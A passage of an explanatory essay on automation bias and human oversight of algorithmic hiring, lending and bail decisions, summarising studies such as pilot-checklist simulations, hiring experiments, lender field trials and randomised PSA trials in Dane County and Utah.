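# Automation bias, skill loss, homogenisation and responsibility gaps in automated decisions, and whether scale makes them worse

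## How hiring, lending and recidivism decisions are automated

An algorithmic decision system is software that scores, ranks or classifies people or cases, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, and banks use them to assess borrowers. Courts use them to predict recidivism, which means estimating the chance that a defendant or offender will face a new arrest or conviction. Some systems use machine learning to find patterns in records of earlier cases, and others apply rules that managers wrote.

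Inaccuracy and discrimination are old concerns about these systems. A score may be wrong about the person, and wrong or unfavourable scores may affect some groups more than others.

Four further concerns involve the people and institutions around the software. Automation bias means following a machine's output, or failing to act because it gives no warning, despite available evidence that the machine is wrong. Skill loss means that people lose a skill they once had, or newcomers never acquire it, because a machine now does the work. Homogenisation means that different employers, banks or courts make more similar decisions than they would if each decided independently, so one person may be refused everywhere. A responsibility gap occurs when it seems someone should answer for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for being responsible.

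The same concerns arise in automated science, where AI systems carry out several steps of the research themselves, such as choosing hypotheses, running experiments, analysing results and writing papers. These systems produce claims about the world rather than decisions about people, and scientists fill the role of the recruiter or judge.

### One case in each domain

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the path of a typical job application in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The candidate submits a CV or answers a chatbot's questions, and the employer's software looks for certain words, skills or qualifications and turns what it finds into a score or rank. A high score may lead to an interview with the hiring manager, while a score below a set threshold can mean rejection before any recruiter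 has seen the application. Some employers also score psychometric tests, behaviour games and recorded video interviews, according to the ICO's *Key findings*. Employers also filter out candidates who give the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions at the start, such as whether they have the right to work in the UK. The ICO does not count this as an automated decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating anything.

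*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how German banks decide on consumer loans, drawing on a roundtable and interviews with 19 experts, ten of them employees of lenders. The bank's software combines its own data on the applicant, such as income, spending and account history, with a credit score from an outside agency, usually Schufa. It then shows the front-desk employee a traffic light. Green means the employee should generally approve the loan, and red means rejection. Yellow means the software has no clear recommendation, so the file goes to a risk analyst, who looks at further criteria and can decide largely independently of the software.

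Staff can also handle a case entirely outside the automated process. One adviser described a man who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension began. The money easily covered the gap, but the rating system had no field for such a case and registered him as having no income.

Some American courts use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a set of risk-assessment tools owned by the company Equivant. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, describes how the score reaches the judge. An officer gathers the defendant's answers to a questionnaire, the criminal record and their own observations of the defendant. The general recidivism scale covers age, drug use, criminal associates, early signs of juvenile delinquency, and trouble at school or work, and one question is about how hard the defendant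 finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The officer includes the scores in a narrative report, on which the district attorney bases a sentencing recommendation. The judge reads the score with the rest of the evidence. Neither the judge nor the defendant sees the calculation, which is a trade secret. Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant, challenged this secrecy as far as the state's supreme court.

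### The parts of the pipeline

Automating hiring, lending and recidivism decisions usually begins with records of earlier applicants, borrowers or offenders. The developer picks a target variable from these records, which is the outcome the software will predict. The target is nearly always a stand-in for what the organisation cares about. A court wants to know about future crime, but developers can count only reports, arrests and convictions, and *Supervising Automated Decisions* points out that these are a poor measure of the crime that actually happens. Banks have a better target, since loan default is close to what they want to avoid.

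Hiring is the hardest of the three decisions to automate, because no database records who would make a good employee. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied recommendations from the vendor pymetrics, which asked applicants to play online games. Pymetrics trained each model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played from how random people in its database played. The model therefore measures how closely an applicant resembles current employees.

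The software then gives each new case a score, and a threshold turns the score into an action. The pymetrics models scored applicants between 0 and 1 and recommended only those above 0.5. The score is an estimate about the person, but the organisation chooses the threshold, which may depend on how many people it can interview or how many bad loans it can absorb. A rule-based system like that of the German banks uses managers' instructions instead of learned patterns, though the result still reflects the applicant's past through the credit agency's score. Some systems end with a human step.

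### False positives and false negatives

Suppose that a court system scores 1,000 defendants, releases all of them and follows them for two years. The software flags everyone above the threshold as high risk. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 200 | 150 (false positives) | 350 |
| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives) | 550 | 650 |
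| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a case the software flags in which the predicted event does not happen, and a false negative is a case it does not flag in which the event does happen. The false positive rate here is 150 out of the 700 people with no new arrest, or 21%, and the false negative rate is 100 out of the 300 people with a new arrest, or 33%. The software classifies 750 of the 1,000 people correctly, but 43% of those it flags have no new arrest.

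If the court raises the threshold so that the software flags only 200 people, of whom 130 are later arrested again, false positives fall from 150 to 70 and false negatives rise from 100 to 170. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so only a better score can reduce both.

Lending software predicts default, so refusing someone who would have repaid is a false positive. Hiring software usually predicts suitability instead, so rejecting a good candidate is a false negative.

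### Selective labels

The table assumes a court that releases everyone, which no real court does. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends, and an employer learns how a candidate performs only if it hires them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or label, exists only for people who were hired, lent to or released.

Organisations don't see the errors that hurt applicants. A bank's accounts show its bad loans but not the refused applicants who would have repaid. An organisation that looks only at its own results may therefore mistake a strict threshold for an accurate one. Training data has the same gap. For example, pymetrics used current employees as examples of success and random profiles as examples of failure, because nobody knew how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

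Comparing people's decisions with software's is also difficult. If a judge detains a defendant whom the software rated as low risk, nobody can check which assessment was right. Two methods can partly address this. Where cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, lenient judges release some people whom strict ones would have held, and researchers can look at what those people did. A lender can approve a few applicants below its cut-off and see whether they repay. Neither method provides any information about people whom every decision-maker refuses.

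### Where the person stands

Human involvement takes three forms. In one, the system advises a person who decides every case, as a judge formally does. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiter who reviews all the scores and answers, consults the CVs and decides on each candidate.

In other arrangements a person reviews only the cases the system passes on. The hiring manager interviews only the applicants above the threshold, whom the employer's software rates as most promising, while the risk analyst receives only the yellow files, which the bank's software marks as doubtful. Neither reviewer sees errors in the remaining cases.

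Banks in some cases fully automate decisions on small retail loans, although AI models mostly support human decisions on credit, according to the European Central Bank's (ECB) *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). At some banks, the "human in the loop" only explained the decision to customers who asked. These findings come from workshops with 13 banks, whose accounts the ECB did not assess as a supervisor.

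The same system can advise a person on some cases and decide others itself. In one ICO case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review all of them, but concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button.

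Most of the employers the ICO spoke to described their tools as decision support, but the regulator concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that in practice they were using them to make solely automated decisions. It spoke to over 30 employers, who volunteered to talk between March 2025 and January 2026. The inquiry covered their processes and not the outcomes for candidates, so it does not show whether the rejections were mistaken.

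### Why organisations use these systems

The most obvious reason to automate decisions is volume. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 trainee posts. Reading each application for five minutes would take more than 800 hours, and software reduces both the delay and the wage bill.

Automation can also make lending decisions more consistent. A German bank adviser told Züger and colleagues that some credit staff turn down a customer because the bank once had a default in the same sector. Software that looks only at the figures would ignore that default, which the adviser thought could be an advantage or a disadvantage.

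Banks also cite accuracy. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that banks using AI for credit scoring expect it to improve risk assessment and lower default rates. The accuracy argument is much older than AI in banks. *Supervising Automated Decisions* recounts a 1943 study by Sarbin in which an equation with two inputs, school rank and an aptitude test, predicted the marks of 162 college freshmen slightly better than counsellors who also had interviews and personality tests. The equation was also far cheaper than the counsellors. Later studies found much the same about accuracy in predicting employee performance and recidivism.

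Many organisations seem not to check whether their AI investments deliver the expected benefits. SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 56% said they did not formally measure the success of these investments. Singh and colleagues found that banks struggle to put a financial figure on the benefits.

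### How widely they use them

Estimates of how many employers automate hiring depend heavily on what a survey counts. In the SHRM survey, 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in human resources, rising to 60% among the largest organisations. Resume Genius, a company that sells tools for writing résumés, polled 1,000 American hiring managers for a 2026 report. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, but only 35% said they used it to screen or rank applications. Bommasani and colleagues cite a far higher figure from earlier work, which found that over 90% of US employers rely on algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Definitions probably explain part of the difference, since "algorithm" can include simple filters that a personnel manager would not call AI.

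In a UK survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking platform, 37% said they automated rejections entirely. In a 2025 survey by the Institute of Student Employers, 70% of employers expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years. The ICO cites both surveys.

The headline figures for banks are higher, but they cover much more than lending. The European Banking Authority put the share of EU banks that deploy AI at 92% in September 2025, but its *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) counts everything from fraud detection to drafting meeting minutes. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of financial firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024) reports that 55% of the uses involved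 some automated decision-making, again across all of finance.

The number is much smaller for credit scoring alone. Ten of the banks in the ECB workshops used AI for credit scoring, and they made up about 67% of the large, directly supervised banks that reported such systems in production, which implies a total of roughly 15. The supervisors' data for 2024 covered 110 banks, so about one in seven had AI credit scoring in production, if the two numbers refer to the same year. Automated lending is more common than this suggests, because the count leaves out rule-based systems like the German traffic light. Züger and colleagues noticed that front-line staff called that system "AI" while managers insisted that it was not machine learning.

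*Supervising Automated Decisions* reports that corrections departments, lawyers and courts across the United States use COMPAS, a recidivism prediction tool, in plea negotiations, bail applications, sentencing, probation and contact after release. A COMPAS score can therefore be used at several stages of the same defendant's case. The paper gives no figures for how many courts or defendants this involves.

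## What automation bias is and when deferring to a machine is an error

Employers, banks and courts often rely on a recruiter, loan officer or judge to catch an algorithmic decision system's mistakes. Automation bias makes people worse at this. The term comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave the standard definition in *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots, where they applied the term to the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as a pilot accepting the computer's message instead of reading the instruments.

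These errors take two forms. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong prompt even though other available information contradicts it. For example, a recruiter might reject a candidate because of a low score when the CV open on the screen shows that the candidate is well qualified. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, a pilot using autopilot may miss a slow drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter no longer matches the flight plan.

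Both errors require contrary evidence that the person could have used. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats this requirement as part of the concept. On its account, a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may show automation bias only if there were visible discrepancies on the instruments.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias more loosely, as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. This definition covers more cases but does not specify how much reliance is too much.

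### The engine-fire simulation

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) describes the best-known demonstration of automation bias, a flight simulation that compared crews using two kinds of electronic checklist with crews using a paper one. The automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of pilots followed this advice even though cockpit indicators contradicted it, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same error.

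These percentages may come from very few crews. In *Electronic checklists*, Degani and Palmer (1991) describe a NASA simulation with twelve airline crews, two electronic checklists and a paper one. If the engine fire was part of that simulation, as seems likely, about four crews used each checklist, and the contrast is between three crews and one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction about one time in four. Mosier, Palmer and Degani also concluded that working from memory discouraged crews from gathering information, so automation was not the only possible cause of such errors.

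*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a larger experiment that provides better evidence. Eighty students watched gauges and a map while steering a simulated aircraft. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, even though the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

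The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An aid can cause new errors while reducing the total, so evidence of automation bias alone does not show that people would decide better without the machine.

### Saving effort or trusting too much

One explanation for automation bias is that people avoid mental effort, so they stop looking once a machine gives them an answer, whatever they think of the machine. The other is that they trust the machine more than its performance warrants.

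Skitka tested these explanations with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined that a flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. They made 18 choices, each time knowing the reliability of the computer and the gauges as percentages. Most followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors occur mainly because people fail to check other sources, since these students did not discount the gauges once they had the readings. However, the students did not have to look for the readings themselves, and real reviewers rarely know each source's reliability as a percentage.

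In two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, one source indicated that action was needed and the other indicated that it was not. Students tended to favour the source that indicated action, whether it was the computer or the gauges. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be a preference for acting.

There is also evidence for excessive trust. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes increased participants' trust in it, even though the researchers had told them that it had made twice as many errors as the participants had. But excessive trust of this kind does not explain why Skitka's students followed their aid when it was wrong, since they thought its instructions were correct about 82% of the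 time when the true figure was 94%.

The two explanations may apply to different situations. In studies by Skitka and her colleagues, belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted compliance when the contrary data were easy to see. When people had to search for the data, that belief mattered much less than their attention and effort.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues use this difference to distinguish two types of automation bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine without looking at easily accessible contrary evidence. They regard this as a kind of negligence. In strong automation bias, the person has looked at the evidence and still defers to the machine, treating its judgement as more credible simply because it comes from the machine. They argue that this deference undermines the person's autonomy and duty to exercise judgement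 when the stakes are high.

The manager in the ICO's case study who only glanced at red-rated candidates before rejecting them is close to weak bias, if there was time to read their answers. A clearer example is an experiment in which Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated system. In simple cases, wrong advice raised commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3% compared with no decision support, and the students checked less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

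Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate strong bias with a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. This improved the estimate in 29 cases, but in 38 it replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one.

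People can follow a machine's mistake even after looking at the information that shows it is wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system, most of them with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 participants followed it. Seven had not fully checked the diagnosis, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Participants who caught the mistake spent much longer on the contradictory readings than on ordinary ones, while those who missed it did not slow down. Manzey and colleagues called this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect.

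They then ran a second experiment with 88 students, in which they stopped the simulation right after each student's decision and asked what the student had seen. Together, the results suggested that people make commission errors in three ways: they check incompletely, they check inattentively, or they understand the evidence but discount it. For an employer or court, this means a record that a reviewer opened a file does not show that the reviewer took in its contents.

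### Complacency, anchoring and outside pressure

Complacency, which is close to weak automation bias, means detecting a system's malfunctions less well when supervising automation than when doing the task by hand. It can occur even when the machine offers no advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded that the two overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention.

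Anchoring is the pull of an initial figure on later estimates, whether the figure comes from a machine, a colleague or a random draw. A judge who distrusts a risk score may still be influenced by it. One way to separate anchoring from automation bias is to give people the same advice under different labels, since anchoring should work under either label. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants decided whether to cooperate with another player. Among those who had judged the other player very likely not to cooperate, 6% of a control group cooperated. The share rose to 44% when advice labelled as coming from AI encouraged cooperation, while advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

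People may also follow a machine they don't trust because disagreeing with it is risky. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were especially reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk. People who defer for this reason are responding to their institution's incentives and need not have any bias in favour of the machine.

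### Reviewers without time or evidence

Suppose a reviewer has ten seconds per application, and the evidence that the score is wrong is on the fourth page of the file. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if someone with the right expertise for the role could, with their best effort, recognise that it contradicts the machine's output. They exclude evidence that workload or design makes unreasonably hard to reach, so this reviewer, whose employer has set a task nobody could do properly, does not show automation bias.

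The same paper applies this reasoning to Lavender, a system the Israel Defense Forces used to produce lists of potential targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly approved targets after as little as a few seconds each. The paper argues that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias.

Reviewers under time pressure can still show automation bias. A reviewer who has ten seconds and ignores a contradiction on the first line of the file could have caught it. Bias also occurs without time pressure. In the pathology experiment, it was no more frequent when experts had to hurry, although their mistakes became larger.

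Another reviewer might see only the score and have no file to consult. This person can't show automation bias under the 1998 definition. An organisation could therefore eliminate automation bias by hiding the evidence from its reviewers, but their approval would then add no protection against error, so a low rate of automation bias is not enough to show that human oversight works.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

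Jovchevski and colleagues consider an objection to the idea of strong bias. A pathologist who is unsure of her own estimate and knows that the software has a good record may be sensible to defer to it. The pathology experiment did not control for confidence, so some of the apparent bias may have been rational deference.

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no cases correctly 90% of the time, a reviewer is correct 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they disagree 260 times. The system is right in 180 of these (0.9 × 0.2 × 1,000), or about 69%, and the reviewer is right in the other 80 (0.1 × 0.8 × 1,000). A reviewer with no other information would make 100 errors by always deferring to the system and 200 by never deferring.

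A reviewer who always defers to the system abandons a correct answer 80 times. An experimenter who counted only those cases would record 80 instances of automation bias, but the reviewer could not tell them apart from the 180 in which deferring helped. Following wrong advice is therefore not in itself a bias. This holds however much the reviewer's and the system's errors overlap, because at these accuracy rates the system is right in at least two-thirds of disagreements.

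Now suppose there is a warning sign, such as a foreign qualification that the system often misreads. The sign appears in 70% of the cases the system gets wrong and 5% of those it gets right, which is 70 of the 100 errors and 45 of the 900 correct answers. When the sign is present, the chance that the system is wrong therefore rises from 10% to 70 out of 115, or about 61%. Ignoring the sign is a mistake even when the system turns out to be right.

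The reviewer can also combine the sign with their own judgement. If the sign is equally common whether or not the reviewer is right, the 260 disagreements divide as follows:

| | Warning sign | No warning sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Reviewer right | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Total | 65 | 195 | 260 |

When the reviewer and the system disagree, the reviewer is right in 86% of cases where the sign is present, and the system is right in 88% of cases where it is absent. The best policy is to overrule the system only in the 65 disagreements where the sign is present, which reduces total errors from 100 to 53. A reviewer who defers to the system in those 65 cases shows automation bias. One who also overrules it in the other 195 shows algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice when following it would give better decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues note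 that people often do this after seeing an algorithm make a mistake, even when it performs better than they do.

Their own reply to the objection describes a loan officer who thinks a business owner with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. The software rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the software's training data contain too few people with gig-economy incomes, but defers because it has generally been accurate. Jovchevski and colleagues say that if the decision proves incorrect, we can call it biased despite the officer's low confidence.

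They are right that low confidence does not excuse the officer, but whether the decision proves incorrect should not matter. The officer relied on the software's average accuracy despite having specific information about why this case might be an exception. Deferring was a mistake if that information made the software less likely than the officer to be right. Thin training data alone does not show this, because the software might still outperform the officer on such applicants.

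The right policy also depends on how bad each error is. If wrongly rejecting someone is three times as bad as wrongly accepting them, a reviewer should overrule a rejection whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 25%. In the example, that chance is 31% in an average disagreement, assuming the system is as accurate about rejections as about acceptances. A reviewer who disagrees with a rejection should therefore overrule it even without a warning sign, although the system is more likely to be right.

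Reviewers seldom know any of these percentages, and the selective labels problem makes them hard to estimate.

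## Whether recruiters, loan officers and judges over-rely on algorithms

Researchers usually test for over-reliance by comparing the decisions people make with and without a machine's advice. Any difference shows that the advice influenced them. Automation bias is harder to establish because researchers often can't tell which advice was wrong. For example, they can't observe whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem.

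### Choosing between equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a hiring system that favours one race. They analysed the choices of 528 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and other participants had rated the four men's work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant picked him. In every remaining trial, the participant had therefore picked both men from one group and one from the other.

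Participants did this once without AI and then three times with simulated AI recommendations. Neutral recommendations included one man from each group, while severely biased ones included only the two men from one group. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose both white candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
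| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

The researchers also tested a moderate bias, based on how often three real language models had favoured white candidates for the same jobs. Participants' choices closely matched these recommendations, with no statistically significant difference. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were partly influenced by them. When the recommendations were severely biased towards non-white candidates, these participants were 44.6% less likely to select mostly white candidates for high-status jobs.

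The trial without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. Neither is likely to explain much of the result, since participants saw the neutral and biased recommendations in random order and the biased ones had large effects compared with the neutral ones.

The recommendations strongly influenced participants, but the experiment does not show automation bias as defined earlier. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so nothing in the CVs contradicted a recommendation to interview one of them. Participants also received the same payment whoever they chose, so following the software was an easy way to break a tie. The only warning sign was the racial pattern in the recommendations, and each participant saw just one severely biased set.

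Breaking ties this way still causes harm. If each of thousands of vacancies attracts more good candidates than the employer can interview, a biased tie-breaker will repeatedly exclude the same group, even though no single rejection looks wrong. The participants were not professional recruiters, but an exploratory analysis found no sign that those with hiring experience were less influenced.

### Professionals who ignored useful advice

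An experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany produced a very different result. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as job and loan applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to give back. The researchers therefore knew how every applicant had performed, including those the professionals would later reject.

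Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. The screen showed the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Human resources staff earned more if a person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if a borrower had returned more money. While 460 professionals decided alone, 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" system that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

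The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but neither very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always choosing the applicant with the better grade. Those with AI earned no more than those without it.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The label fits the results, because the professionals saw the same characteristics that the software used and had no private information to justify overruling it. It fits their attitudes less well, because the 13 professionals interviewed afterwards were generally positive about using AI at work. They complained that they received no feedback on their own performance or the software's, and wanted more guidance on when to override it. Without such feedback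 and guidance, people might ignore good advice because they cannot tell that it is good.

The advice did affect which groups the professionals favoured. Without AI, they favoured women over men. This difference disappeared with the fair system, while the generic system led them to favour men and discriminate against Italians. Even advice with a weak influence can therefore pass on discrimination. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

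The two hiring experiments measured different things, so their 90% and 55% are not directly comparable. Still, the professionals had more reason than Wilson's participants to rely on their own judgement, because the applicants in each pair visibly differed, the professionals had already stated which characteristics they valued, and their choices affected their pay. Wilson's participants had to choose between candidates whom the researchers had made equal.

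### Following advice that fits one's own views

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it agrees with what one already believes. It could make human oversight worse than no oversight, since a prejudiced reviewer would accept an algorithm's prejudiced recommendations and overrule the fair ones.

Gaudeul and colleagues report that professionals followed the generic system more often when its preferences matched their own. But this would happen even if the advice had no effect on anyone, because a manager who prefers men would choose many of the same applicants as software that favours men, even without seeing its advice. To show selective adherence, researchers need to find that advice changes people's decisions more when it fits their views.

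The experiment does not show this. The professionals' own preferences had about the same influence on their choices whether they used the fair system, the generic system or no system. This result also counts against another worry the researchers tested, that prejudiced people might use a fair score as a baseline and discriminate more precisely.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested selective adherence more directly in three Dutch experiments. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In an experiment with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, but whether it came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. An experiment with 1,345 civil servants did not find this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that these officials were unusually alert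 to discrimination, because the experiment came shortly after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of an algorithm in childcare benefit cases. The evidence for selective adherence is therefore mixed, and the effect, where it occurs, may have little to do with whether the advice comes from an algorithm.

### Lenders who can change the recommendation

Researchers can use repayment records to check whether lenders' changes to a recommendation help. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran a field experiment with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The companies subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network gave each of their customers a credit score and a recommended credit limit. The researchers randomly gave half of the companies a slider that let them raise or lower the score and limit, and told them to use it to add their expertise and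 private information.

The increase in deviation from the recommended limits was 18% larger at companies with the slider than in the control group. These companies made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, which moved credit towards customers with lower scores without raising total lending.

Their customers' later payments and credit scores improved compared with the control group's. The improvement in credit risk came from very opaque private firms, meaning those with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for other borrowers. Where several lenders competed for the same customer, credit risk worsened but sales orders rose. This suggests that companies knowingly took more risk to win business, rather than misjudging whether the customer would pay.

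Some lenders therefore had information before the experiment that they weren't using. Costello and colleagues found that many lenders needed a Credit2B report to get a loan approved, and that some employers required staff to follow it strictly. Such rules can cause over-reliance even when the lender has no automation bias. The experiment tracked payment behaviour and credit scores for only a few months, so it does not show how the changes affected defaults in the long run.

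Research since 2019 has looked more closely at loan officers. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University described a field experiment in which officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically than when encouraged to accept them automatically. This is the closest the lending studies come to evidence of automation bias, since the officers could evidently recognise some bad recommendations when they looked for them. The experiment does not show how often officers accept bad recommendations without either instruction.

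*The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation of research on a Chinese small-business lender, reports that loan officers made the company's decisions until 2020 and that AI made them alone from 2021. In mid-2023 the company brought officers back to make decisions based on AI recommendations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that the officers added more to profits when decisions involved more soft information, such as an impression of the owner that is hard to quantify. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

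*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans approved by people. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on the risky and complex ones. This suggests that lenders should not give cases to people just because they are difficult. Loan officers seem most useful when they know something that isn't in the data, and they don't always have such knowledge in complicated cases.

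### Judges who see a risk score

The best evidence from courts comes from randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that many American courts use when deciding whether to release someone before trial. It uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to estimate the risk of a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. A local formula turns these estimates into a recommendation.

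*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge could release people without a deposit or require them to pay cash bail first. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw the PSA and its recommendation. The researchers also calculated recommendations for the other half, which shows how often the judge agreed with them without seeing them. The percentages below come from the paper's case counts.

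| PSA recommendation | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Release | 85% | 89% |

Seeing the PSA raised the judge's overall agreement with its recommendations by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), but the judge still rejected almost half of its recommendations for cash bail. The share of people who received cash bail was about 25% in both groups, so the PSA mainly affected who received it.

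Randomisation also let the researchers compare errors despite the selective labels problem. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. If the judge releases five fewer of these people per hundred cases in one group, five more in that group must have received unnecessary cash bail. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing the total number of unnecessary bail decisions in either group.

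They found no significant difference in errors. The PSA influenced the judge without measurably improving or worsening the decisions, so the trial provides no evidence of automation bias. The trial cannot rule out automation bias in individual cases, because the effects of following some wrong recommendations and some helpful ones might have cancelled out. Ben-Michael and colleagues reached the same conclusions in the version published in the journal *PNAS* in September 2025, which still used interim data.

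Following the PSA in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Whether that would be worse overall depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge's decisions preferable if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. The researchers also found that seeing the PSA's recommendations did not make the judge significantly better at rejecting the wrong ones.

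Judges in a larger trial in Utah disagreed with the PSA in the opposite direction. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges decided from a file without a hearing. The file contained the charges and a short sworn statement, usually from the arresting officer, and judges could also search the person's criminal history. The PSA recommended release but the judge imposed cash bail in 52.7% of cases where the judge did not see the score and 46.1% where the judge did. These appear to be shares of all cases. If so, when the PSA recommended release, judges imposed cash bail about 80% of the time without the score and 72% with it.

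On the same reading, seeing the PSA raised judges' agreement with it by about six percentage points in Utah, close to the effect in Dane County. The consequences for defendants differed because Utah's judges had been much harsher than the PSA. Agreeing with it more often meant releasing more people, from roughly 18% of cases to 24%.

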